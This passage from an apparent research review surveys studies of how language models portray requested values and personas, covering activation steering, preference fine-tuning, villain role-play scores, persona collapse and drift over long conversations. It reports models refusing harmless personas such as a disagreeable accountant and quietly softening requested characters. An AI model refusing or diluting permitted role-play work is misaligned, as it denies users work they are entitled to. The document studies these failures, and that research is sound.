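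GPT-4o did the same exercise in two ways, once with only the instructions and once with a particular participant's values and thinking style. A separate group of 75 people then rated tasks from 0 to 10 for qualities such as fun, novelty and physical demand, without knowing who had written them.

In the human tasks, people who put openness to change above conservation wrote tasks that raters found more novel and more fun. The difference between self-enhancement and self-transcendence had no such effect. GPT-4o's tasks differed from the human ones in many ways, whether or not it had a participant's profile:

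| Type of task | People | GPT-4o without a profile | GPT-4o with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Involves several players, when another person is in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

Mental and artistic activities made up 74 per cent of the tasks GPT-4o wrote when given a profile. Raters found these tasks more mentally demanding, less physically demanding, more novel and more fun than people's.

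Lu and colleagues conclude that describing someone's values in a prompt doesn't reproduce how those values guide the person's behaviour. But their comparisons show a slightly different result, that GPT-4o's tasks were unlike people's overall. GPT-4o could suggest music more often than pillow fights for every participant and still give the more adventurous ones more novel tasks. It would then portray the average person inaccurately but respond correctly to differences in values.

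The small changes between the last two columns can't answer this question either. The profiles came from 176 people with different priorities, so their effects could cancel out in the overall percentages. The relevant test is whether GPT-4o wrote more novel tasks for profiles high in openness to change. Raters scored one task for each profile, so the study has the data for it, but the paper doesn't report the result.

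Even a perfect imitation might not clearly pass that test, so a failure would be weak evidence that GPT-4o's tasks lacked the link between openness to change and novelty. The human link was modest, with a coefficient of 0.152 and a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.28, and it was estimated from 575 tasks, compared with 176 rated tasks from GPT-4o.

### Do the standards explain the conflict?

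I think differences in what the studies measure explain most of the split in results. The studies with encouraging results test whether a value is visible in the text, while the two with discouraging results test whether the text fits the people who hold that value. The reply about influential circles would surely pass a judge's test for power, but Han and colleagues use it as an example of what goes wrong when text is compared with real people.

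But the studies also used different models and reply formats. Both discouraging results come from GPT-4o, while Zhang and colleagues tested several models from 2026, and newer models might sound less forced. Han and colleagues limited replies to 30 words and banned the value's name, whereas the personas could explain their reasoning freely. An explanation gives a judge more evidence of the persona's values, since a strategist who defends a dam will probably say why national power matters.

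Scoring the same texts by all three standards would remove these differences. GPT-4o's 80 replies are a good place to start because people have already rated them. A judge model could score them for all ten values, along with replies to the same questions when no value was requested. If the judge identified the requested value in 70 of the 80 replies, but only nine matched the people who hold it, the standard would matter more than the model.

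### Changing the model's activations

When prompting produces a caricature or too little of a value, researchers can intervene inside the model. A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model writes. To steer a model towards security, a researcher would:

1. Collect pairs of replies to the same questions, one that expresses security and one that doesn't.
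2. Run them all through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average activations for the second group from the average for the first. The result is a direction, *v*, that separates the two groups.
4. Add a multiple of this direction to the activations each time the model produces a new token.

new activations = old activations + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the effect. If it is too small, the text hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model begins to repeat itself or write nonsense. The method is attractive for moderate profiles because α can take any value in between, unlike the instruction to follow a single supreme principle.

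A profile with several values needs several directions, and these may overlap. Suppose that the directions for security and benevolence both have a length of 1 and overlap by 0.5 (their dot product). A researcher wants to move the model 2 units towards security and 1 towards benevolence, so she adds 2 units of one direction and 1 of the other. The actual movement is:

- towards security: 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5
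- towards benevolence: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

Benevolence moves twice as far as she intended. To get the right result, she has to find amounts *a* and *b* that allow for the overlap:

*a* + 0.5*b* = 2 and 0.5*a* + *b* = 1

The solution is *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. In this example, steering towards security alone produces all the benevolence she wants. Values on opposite sides of the circle create the reverse problem. If stimulation and tradition overlap by −0.6, adding 1 unit of each moves the model only 0.4 units towards either. This would make it difficult to portray a person who loves both travel and religious ritual.

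These calculations describe movement inside the model, and the text may not change in proportion. The result also depends on the examples used in the first step. If GPT-4o wrote them while role-playing, the direction may capture its exaggerated portrayal of power as well as power itself. Replies that people who value power found similar to their own thinking would be a better source, but their wording might have too little in common to produce a clear direction.

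### Fine-tuning on preferred replies

Preference fine-tuning changes the model permanently. The training data consist of questions with two replies each, one of which fits the requested profile better. In a common version, direct preference optimisation, the model learns to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. A copy of the original model provides the starting point:

margin = change in log P(better reply) − change in log P(worse reply)

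loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. At the start the model is unchanged, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the log-probability of the better reply then rises from −40 to −38, while that of the worse reply falls from −35 to −36. The margin is 2 − (−1) = 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.55. The worse reply is still more probable than the better one, so more training is needed.

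Training a separate model for every profile would be impractical, because even three levels for each of ten values give 59,049 possible profiles. Researchers can instead include the profile in each training question, so that one model learns to respond to many profiles. The same pair of replies then appears with different profiles, and the better reply for a cautious person may be the worse one for an adventurer. This discourages the model from learning a single tone that raters like.

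The model learns to meet the standard of whoever chooses the better reply. If a judge model chooses, training will reward text that displays the value clearly, and the judge might choose the advice about influential circles. Ordinary raters could cause a different problem. The raters in the study by Lu and colleagues found GPT-4o's tasks more fun and more novel than people's, so a model trained on such preferences would move further from what people actually do. The researchers suspect this has already happened, because routine activities such as resting and cleaning are unlikely to impress a rater.

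If the model is meant to resemble real people, the preferences should come from people with known profiles. Value Portrait contains about 24,000 human ratings of its 520 replies and each rater's PVQ-21 scores. For each question, a researcher could find the raters closest to the requested profile and treat the reply they rated highest as the preferred one. Many of these choices would be uncertain, because people's profiles only weakly predict their ratings of individual replies. A larger dataset would help, as would answers that participants write themselves.

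The fine-tuned model would then need to be tested on new questions and new people. Lai and colleagues' fine-tuned models could raise their scores by learning to pick the less ethical action regardless of the role. A model trained on these preferences could learn a similar shortcut, such as mentioning contracts and insurance whenever the profile is high in security. New questions about friendship or holidays would reveal this shortcut, because security-minded people seldom mention contracts or insurance when answering them.

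## Which profiles do models portray badly, and why?

Models portray selfish characters less faithfully than kind ones, and personas that ought to differ often come out alike. Safety training, in which developers teach a model to avoid harmful replies, could explain the results for villains fairly well, but it doesn't explain why models also portray some harmless profiles badly, and the evidence for it is only correlational. Experiments give better support to a second explanation, that a model's default profile influences how it portrays others, although weakening that influence doesn't reliably make the requested character appear.

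### From saints to villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a character's morals affect the portrayal by having 18 models act out scenes from fiction. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, uses 200 characters from each of four moral levels, which Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned.

| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Heroic and unselfish, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
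| Flawed but good | Mean well, but have faults or use doubtful methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | Put themselves first and manipulate others, without necessarily wishing them harm | 2.71 |
| Villains | Set out to hurt people, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

The model receives a description of the character, a list of traits and the scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A judge model then lists everything the character says, does or thinks that conflicts with the traits, and rates each mistake from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe):

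score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of the ratings) − 0.1 × (highest rating) + 0.15 × (character's turns)

For example, a villain who speaks six times and makes two mistakes, rated 3 and 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1. The 0.43 drop from flawed characters to egoists therefore amounts to slightly less than one extra point of error per character. The difference is modest, but it appeared in nearly every model. The pattern was the same whether the prompt used "you are" or "you are playing" the character, and letting models reason first didn't help.

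Yi and colleagues also calculated the average penalty for characters with each trait. It was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the traits with the highest penalties were hypocrisy (3.55), deceitfulness (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). The researchers attribute these high penalties to a conflict with the honesty and helpfulness that developers train into models.

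Some of their other figures fit this account poorly. Even among the moral paragons, loyal characters had a penalty of 3.43, slightly more than the 3.39 for manipulative villains, although developers have no reason to train models against loyalty. Villains with almost the same traits can also have very different penalties. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89. Chance probably contributes to such extremes, since each character appears in few scenes.

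### Personas that become alike

A model can also fail across a set of personas by giving similar answers for people who should differ. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this persona collapse. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, income, hobbies and levels of five personality traits. They then had eight models fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and compared the results with answers from 2,058 Americans.

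Each completed questionnaire is a point in a space with 44 dimensions, where similar answers lie close together. The researchers measured three properties of the resulting cloud of points:

- **Coverage** is the share of the human range that the personas reach. The researchers draw a sphere around each person, just large enough to take in a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours, and count the spheres that contain at least one persona.
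- **Uniformity** compares two distances: *a*, from random points to the nearest persona, and *b*, from personas to their nearest fellow persona. The score is *a* / (*a* + *b*). It is about 0.5 when the personas are scattered at random and approaches 1 when they form tight clumps.
- **Complexity** is the number of independent ways in which neighbouring personas differ. Along a line, looking twice as far finds twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface it finds four times as many, and the number doubles again with every further dimension.

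| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Qwen3-4B's personas covered most of the human range but varied in only about half as many ways as people do. MiniMax-M2-Her's personas varied widely, but nearly all of that variety fell outside the human range. The mix of personas can't fully explain these results, because Qwen3-32B's answers still fell into separate clusters when the researchers gave it the profiles of the 2,058 real people.

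Models still respond to the persona when their portrayals collapse. When a profile specified a high or low level of a trait, most models ranked the personas correctly on that trait but pushed the two groups much too far apart. Psychologists measure such a difference with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, and call a value of 2 huge. Qwen3-32B's average was 13.7. That could happen if the "high" personas averaged 4.9 on the five-point scale and the "low" ones 1.2, with a spread of only 0.27 within each group, so that what should be hundreds of distinct individuals became two stereotypes.

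The models also judged 131 moral dilemmas while playing personas. A persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in their answers. This figure may understate what the models can do, because the prompt told them to judge as an "impartial third-person observer", which could have encouraged them to put the persona aside.

Unusual combinations of traits sometimes led to refusals. HER-32B, a model trained for role-play, declined to introduce itself as an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, saying that the profile contradicted itself. Xiao and colleagues point out that neurotic, disagreeable accountants exist. The same model refused a persona with an intellectual disability because it might produce a stereotype. Safety training is a plausible cause of the second refusal, but it probably doesn't explain the first, because the accountant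 profile is harmless. There, the model seems to have learned which traits usually go together and treated an uncommon combination as impossible. For the same reason, it might refuse to portray someone who loves both adventure and tradition.

### The values that models leave out

Some values are scarce in models' writing even when the task does not involve villains. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked readers in 14 languages for the morals of 14 novels, which they read in summary. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same task in the role of native speakers from the readers' countries. The two models then labelled all the morals with Schwartz's values.

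Compared with people's morals, the models' morals over-represented common values such as security and benevolence and under-represented power, achievement and hedonism. Both labelling models found this pattern, though they disagreed about how often people expressed any value at all. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9 per cent of the human morals and 2.6 per cent of the models' morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively.

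Wu and Piper also replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because those morals looked too much like a model's work, which may have widened the difference. Nobody asked the models to express power or hedonism, so the result describes their default profile. It does not show whether that default also affects requested roles.

### Refusing, softening and falling short

A bad portrayal can have different causes, and a low score doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the request describes Victor, Mara's deputy at the council, who values power above everything else. Mara tells him about the start-up's offer. A convincing Victor might say, "Take it, you've earned it. I'll let the director know I can cover your work." He sounds generous and gets her job. A model could fail to write this in three ways:

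- **Refusing:** "I can't play someone who manipulates a colleague, but I'm happy to help Mara compare the two jobs."
- **Softening:** "I'd love to run the team one day, but do what's right for you. I'll support you either way."
- **Being unable:** "Go, then! This department is mine, and I'll crush anyone who stands in my way!"

Softening is harder to spot than refusal, because the model stays in character while making the character nicer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had a judge model label replies as fully, somewhat or not at all in role. It would probably label the softened Victor as fully in role, since he never mentions being an AI.

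Telling softening from inability requires evidence that the model could have done better. A model that picks the convincing reply from a list can at least recognise what a man like Victor would say. Its reasoning may also provide evidence. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses the term "suppression" for a value that appears in a model's reasoning but not in its reply. If the reasoning includes Victor's wish for Mara's job but the reply is supportive, the model has probably softened him. The best evidence would be a change to the prompt or the model that produces a convincing Victor.

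One scene in Moral RolePlay resembles the third reply. Two scheming rulers try to outwit each other outside a tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and make physical threats, and the judge deducted 16 points. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and lost 8 points. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceitful language more than open aggression. They may be right, but Claude's rulers were no kinder than the originals, so the model may instead have failed to write convincing scheming.

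### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations could account for these failures, and their predictions differ enough to test.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Safety training discourages some traits | Portrayals get worse as characters become more harmful, and models with less safety training do better |
| The default profile pulls every role towards it | Errors run towards the model's usual answers, and roles far from the default suffer most, even if they are harmless |
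| Models confuse neighbouring values | The text expresses a value close to the requested one, and the model makes the same mistake when it only has to name the value |
| Role prompts contain distracting instructions | Longer or more detailed prompts lower the scores for all profiles, including kind ones |

### Safety training

The decline from paragons to villains fits the first prediction, but if models mainly avoided harm, we would expect the largest drop between egoists, who needn't wish anyone ill, and villains, who do. That drop was only 0.09. The largest drop came earlier, where characters stop putting others first. The four levels may not be evenly spaced, so this only hints that harm avoidance isn't the main cause.

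Rarity doesn't explain the large fall either. Villains made up 2.6 per cent of the characters in the full collection, so models may have read less of their dialogue. But egoists (27.5 per cent) were more common than paragons (23.6 per cent), and models still portrayed egoists worse.

Yi and colleagues point out that Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, do well on a general chatbot leaderboard but ranked only 10th to 16th of 18 at portraying villains. However, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the two lowest places. Reputation is also a poor measure of how much safety training each model received.

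Safety training also doesn't easily explain the result for achievement. In ValAct-15K, Gemini-2.5-Pro's largest drop came when it had to answer as someone who values success, which is not an unsafe value. Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 were both tested on ValAct-15K and on playing villains. Gemini had the larger drop in ValAct-15K but played villains much better, scoring 2.75 to DeepSeek-V3's 2.41. If safety training caused both problems, the same model should have done worse on both tests, although the tasks are different enough that other factors could have reversed the order.

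A direct test would compare the same model before and after safety training, but Yi and colleagues did not run one. Xiao and colleagues also had no versions without safety training, and they call alignment a "plausible, though unproven" contributor to persona collapse. This comparison is difficult because a base model follows role instructions poorly for reasons unrelated to safety.

Better evidence suggests that safety training leaves models able to play harmful characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, prompts designed to make three open models play such characters succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time. The models could evidently produce the content, so when they soften or refuse an openly harmful role, their training is a more likely cause than inability. Subtle deceit may be harder for them to write.

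### The pull of the default profile

Researchers have tested this explanation more directly with interventions. *The Assistant Axis* recorded three models' activations while the models played 275 characters. The characters' activations differed most along one direction, with the models' ordinary assistant persona near one end. In two of the models, narcissists and zealots were among the roles least like the assistant persona.

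When the researchers steered the models along this direction, away from the assistant, the models took on roles more fully. Qwen 3 32B, told to be an economist, normally said that a laboratory in China had developed it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical speech, whatever the role. The test covered 50 roles that were already close to the assistant, such as lawyer, and its questions were about the model's identity, not its values. The result supports the idea that models are pulled towards the assistant, but it doesn't show that steering would improve their portrayal of a narcissist.

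Steering towards the assistant had the opposite effect on harmful roles. When playing an environmental extremist, a model that had recommended destroying equipment now recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. Most replies still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so steering can be used to soften a role deliberately.

This default doesn't come entirely from safety training. When the researchers applied the same steering to base versions of Gemma and Llama, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Later training seems to have built on characters the models had already learned from ordinary text.

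Developers face the same pull when they have a model play a customer or a student in order to test a chatbot. Such simulated users tend to keep cooperating where a real person would lose patience, a tendency called assistant bias. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, and used the difference in activations to steer it towards the user's role. They then had it play struggling maths students and counted how often its messages showed four kinds of behaviour:

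| Behaviour | Real students | Without steering | With strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering nearly corrected the shortage of misunderstandings, but it made the simulated students far too doubtful and error-prone, and they still asked twice as many questions as real students. When the prompt also described an individual student, strong steering reduced similarity to that student on a scale from 1 to 5. The score fell from 3.49 to 3.20 when the prompt described the student's writing style, and from 3.19 to 2.97 when it described how the student interacts.

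Weakening the default by steering seems to have replaced a generic assistant with a generic student, without bringing out the requested profile. This suggests that the default was not merely covering the profile up. With values too, making a model less like an assistant could make it more selfish without making it more like Victor.

Models' default profile helps explain why they portray achievement badly. Huang and colleagues found that models usually rate power, achievement and tradition low when they answer the PVQ as themselves, so a role built on achievement requires some shift away from that default. This explanation also fits the exception in *CLASH*, where addressing the model as "you" helped when the requested value was safety. But it predicts trouble with power and tradition too, and Gemini's largest fall was on achievement alone.

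Persona collapse explains only some of these results. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle answer, 3, for 83.7 per cent of the personality items, which looks like a strong pull towards a neutral default. But this model is Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on fictional characters. Practice at playing roles should have weakened the pull, yet the training cut the model's coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Qwen3-32B's exaggerated personas moved away from the middle, the opposite of what persona collapse predicts.

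### Neighbouring values and crowded prompts

Confusion between neighbouring values could explain some flawed portrayals. A model that mistakes concern for all humanity for kindness to friends, as many did with the Russian texts, would probably write a universalist who is merely kind to friends. But such confusion should lower both recognition and adoption. It may be one reason why models scored poorly on achievement under both instructions in ValAct-15K, though it doesn't explain why Gemini scored even lower when it had to play the role. The evidence that confusion causes flawed portrayals is only correlational. A simple test would be to add a sentence to the request explaining how the value differs from its neighbours, and see whether the portrayals improve.

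Distraction can't explain the difference in how well models portray saints and villains, because Moral RolePlay used the same prompt template for both. Distraction could still contribute to the gap in ValAct-15K, where several role prompts were longer.

Experiments that vary the amount of detail have given mixed results. In tests by Yehudai and colleagues, adding a completed questionnaire to a written description helped some models and hindered others. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, Li and Yao (2026) had GPT-4.1 vote in the 2024 American presidential election as 1,000 personas from each of nine states. It picked the right winner in eight states when the personas included only age, race and sex, but in five when they also included details such as income and education.

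More detail helped in another test, where Li and Yao gave GPT-4.1 extra information about people's health habits and beliefs. Its accuracy in predicting whether they thought medical treatments were worth the cost rose from 59 to 75 per cent. Relevance therefore seems to matter more than length. In the election test, the added details were invented by another language model and increased the predicted Democratic vote in all nine states. Biased details would explain that better than distraction, which should have pushed some states the other way.

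## Does a requested profile last across turns and formats?

A model that begins by playing a cautious woman convincingly can still contradict her within a single reply, answer differently when someone repeats or rewords a question, or drift out of the role over a long conversation. Most measurements of these failures use personality traits, fictional characters or quiz questions. The few that use values suggest that a requested value usually weakens as the conversation goes on, especially if it conflicts with the model's default profile.

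### One sentence out of character

Suppose a model has to advise Mara as someone who values security highly. A judge rates each sentence of this invented reply from 1 (no concern for security) to 5 (great concern):

| Sentence | Rating |
|---|---|
| "Stay at the council." | 5 |
| "A one-year contract gives you nothing to fall back on." | 5 |
| "Ask the start-up to put a permanent offer in writing." | 5 |
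| "Check what would happen to your pension, too." | 4 |
| "Or hand in your notice tomorrow and see where life takes you!" | 1 |

The average is 4, the same as for a reply in which every sentence rates 4. With only a single score for the whole text, the two replies would look equally good, even though the last sentence of the first reply contradicts the other four.

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, therefore score sentences separately. They divide the five-point scale into low, neutral and high bands, with the high band starting at 3.67, and calculate two measures for each text:

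sentence accuracy = sentences in the requested band / all rated sentences

internal consistency = 1 − (standard deviation of the ratings) / 2

The invented reply has a sentence accuracy of 4/5 = 0.8 and an internal consistency of 1 − 1.55/2 = 0.23. The steady reply scores 1 on both.

Shin and colleagues tested 12 models on 15 personas, one high, one neutral and one low for each of five personality traits. GPT-4o rated the sentences, and its ordering of 250 sentence pairs agreed well with people's. Sentence accuracy correlated at 0.91 with whole-text accuracy, so a single score for a text is usually a good guide to its sentences. The exceptions were mainly low personas, such as careless or close-minded people, whose texts could fit the role on average while containing sentences that contradicted it. Longer texts were not much worse than shorter ones, at least up to about 300 words.

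The method suits strong traits better than moderate ones. In one example, a narrator who is "neither extrovert nor introvert" enjoys coffee with friends, finds it draining and then wants to be alone. The passage's sentence accuracy is zero because no single sentence is neutral, but many readers would place the narrator somewhere in the middle. Similarly, a woman who cares moderately about security might insure her house and ride a motorbike.

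### An interview, an essay and a post

GPT-4o's sentence accuracy also depended on what it had to write:

| Persona | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Careless | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Agreeable | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Disagreeable | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Open-minded | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Close-minded | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The interview questions came from a personality questionnaire and contained words connected with the trait. When writing essays and posts, the model had fewer such cues, and it kept to the attractive personas but largely abandoned the unattractive ones. A researcher who only interviewed the careless persona would have greatly overestimated how well it lasts.

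Shin and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the same prompt 30 times and measured how far the sentence ratings in one text would have to shift to match those in another. Converted back to the five-point scale, the average difference between two essays was about 1.1 points for the careless persona and 0.1 for the conscientious one. A single essay is therefore poor evidence of how GPT-4o plays a careless person.

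### Rewording a multiple-choice question

The wording of a question matters even when the model answers with a single letter. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave five open models 41 personas, such as a biologist, a religious person and a Republican, and had them answer about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics. The test measures a model's task performance under a persona, not the values it expresses.

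Guerra-Solano and Li repeated the test in 48 settings, combining four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. (Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word.)

| Model | Average accuracy | Average difference between two settings | Right answers that did not hold in all 48 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 99.96% |
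| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 point | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 52.8% |

The last column covers the questions that a persona got right in at least one setting. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy hardly changed, but it got more than half of these questions wrong in at least one other setting. This is a strict standard, because a model with an independent 98 per cent chance of answering a question correctly in each setting would get it right in all 48 only 38 per cent of the time (0.98⁴⁸).

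Changing how the question was asked caused more instability than changing the temperature or the persona description. Responses were least stable when the prompt asked for an explanation. The best and worst personas also differed between a stable setting and an unstable one, so rewording the task could change a researcher's conclusion about which persona helps.

Huang and colleagues found steady Adoption scores across five wordings, but those scores may hide similar changes. The share of items on which a model picked the same action under all five wordings would show whether they do.

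### Knowing a character's limits

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that recognises a limit on a character's knowledge also respects it in role. For example, a model playing Shakespeare must say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, still as Shakespeare, it must say who taught her chess. The five options include the true answer and "I cannot answer that question", which is the right choice for Shakespeare. Models playing historical characters also get questions about modern things such as smartphones.

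| Model | Recognises the limit | Respects it in role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% |

The kind of limit mattered a great deal for the newer models. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit but answered anyway in only 4.5 per cent of cases about modern things, compared with 87.8 per cent of cases about people outside the character's world. In 519 cases it recognised the limit and then gave the true answer it should have withheld. In 510 of those cases, it also answered correctly when playing the person the question was about.

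Two features of the test probably widen the gap. The right answer to every recognition question is "no", so a model that always said no would score 100 per cent without recognising anything. The prompt for the other task tells the model to answer as the character would, but also to "select the correct answer", which may lead the model to choose the factually correct answer instead.

GPT-4o did much better when both questions came in the same conversation. On questions about people outside the character's world, the share of answers that respected the limit rose from 10.4 to 80.6 per cent. The model had just denied knowing Beth Harmon, so it may have retained the limit or simply avoided contradicting that answer. *CHARM* acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

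The results show that recognising part of a role doesn't guarantee acting on it when the question takes another form. They are only indirect evidence about values, because a single correct answer about Beth Harmon breaks the role of Shakespeare, whereas a woman who values security may occasionally recommend a gamble. The same design would work for values, though. A researcher could ask the model whether this woman would take a job without a permanent contract, then have it play her and advise Mara, once in a separate conversation and once in the same one.

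### After a chat about chess

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), an early study of whether models keep the same values in a role, found that even an unrelated conversation could change them. Models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 famous people. In each role, they had a short conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, and then filled in the PVQ-40. None of these topics should affect how the characters compare on a value, such as whether Gandalf is more benevolent than Sauron.

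The researchers measured two kinds of stability, each as a correlation between the scores after two different conversations:

- **Rank-order stability** compares characters on one value. It is high if Gandalf stays above Sauron on benevolence.
- **Ipsative stability** compares values within one character. It is high if Gandalf keeps ranking benevolence above power.

The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 for Tolkien's characters and 0.50 for the famous people. The human figures in the paper are 0.57 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 for adults followed from 20 to 28. The order of the simulated characters therefore changed more between topics than the order of real people did over those years.

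When Kovač and colleagues lengthened the conversations from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability for Tolkien's characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while ipsative stability stayed high. This can happen if the characters drift towards the same profile, because each then has a steady order of values but the differences between characters become too small to rank reliably. A further analysis in the paper confirmed this convergence. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how stable current models are.

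### A hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

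The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from beginning to end, and added the same test questions to each shortened version. This let them test a character after different amounts of conversation without the test questions affecting the rest of the conversation.

Style, knowledge of the character's background and consistency in role all declined, more so when the user wanted practical help. The characters' personality scores moved away from their intended values and towards those of the same model without a persona. Even the longest conversations were well within the length the models could process, so the models still had the original instruction. But that instruction becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the resulting loss of influence as one proposed cause of the decline. Another is a tendency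 to please the user, which may add to the effect.

Requested values can fade in a similar way. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), the first prompt asked the model to strongly support or strongly oppose benevolence, and the model then answered 100 questions without a reminder. Both positions drifted towards neutral, and the opposition faded slightly faster.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found much less change in simulated societies whose members had value profiles drawn from the World Values Survey. With GPT-4o, only 1.9 per cent of the personas drifted by a strict criterion and 0.8 per cent by a lenient one. But the study compared each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so it understates later changes. By the end, the simulated population also had too many people with combinations of values that were uncommon in the original sample. Since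 the personas drifted so little, much of this distortion must have been present from the first conversations, so low drift does not show that a profile is accurate.

### When the user pushes back

Mara might also argue with the advice. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) staged ten-turn conversations between a model playing the assistant and another playing a user who supported or opposed the assistant's requested value. The conversations set universalism against power, or self-direction against security. Without instructions, all three assistant models leaned towards universalism and self-direction.

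To track the values, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly a text expresses each value. They subtracted the standardised score for power from the one for universalism, and the score for security from the one for self-direction. Drift is the change in this difference between the first turn and the last:

| Assistant model | Values in conflict | No instructions | Told to favour power or security, user agrees | Told to favour power or security, user disagrees |
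|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Universalism and power | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Universalism and power | 0.51 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Universalism and power | −0.01 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | Self-direction and security | −0.87 | −0.09 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-direction and security | 0.33 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Self-direction and security | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.35 |

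Positive numbers mean movement towards universalism or self-direction. When the user disagreed, the assistant drifted away from the requested value in all six cases, and this held after subtracting the drift that occurred without instructions. It did so even when the user agreed, in five of six cases.

The probe processes the whole conversation, so the user's words may explain some of the movement when the user disagrees. They can't easily explain, though, why an assistant moves away from power while the user is arguing for it. But the probe is imperfect, and nobody checked whether a reader would notice these changes in the text.

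### Reminders and training

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on its second and third turns, then obeyed it again after a reminder on the fourth. Liscio and colleagues tested reminders with values. They had a judge model check for drift and add a corrective instruction when needed. Across the six cases where the user disagreed, average drift fell from 1.22 with a single instruction to 0.57 with reminders.

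Activation steering reduced the average to 0.26, but it made some conversations less coherent. Low drift also doesn't prove that a method works well, because a model that barely expressed security at the start can't express much less of it later.

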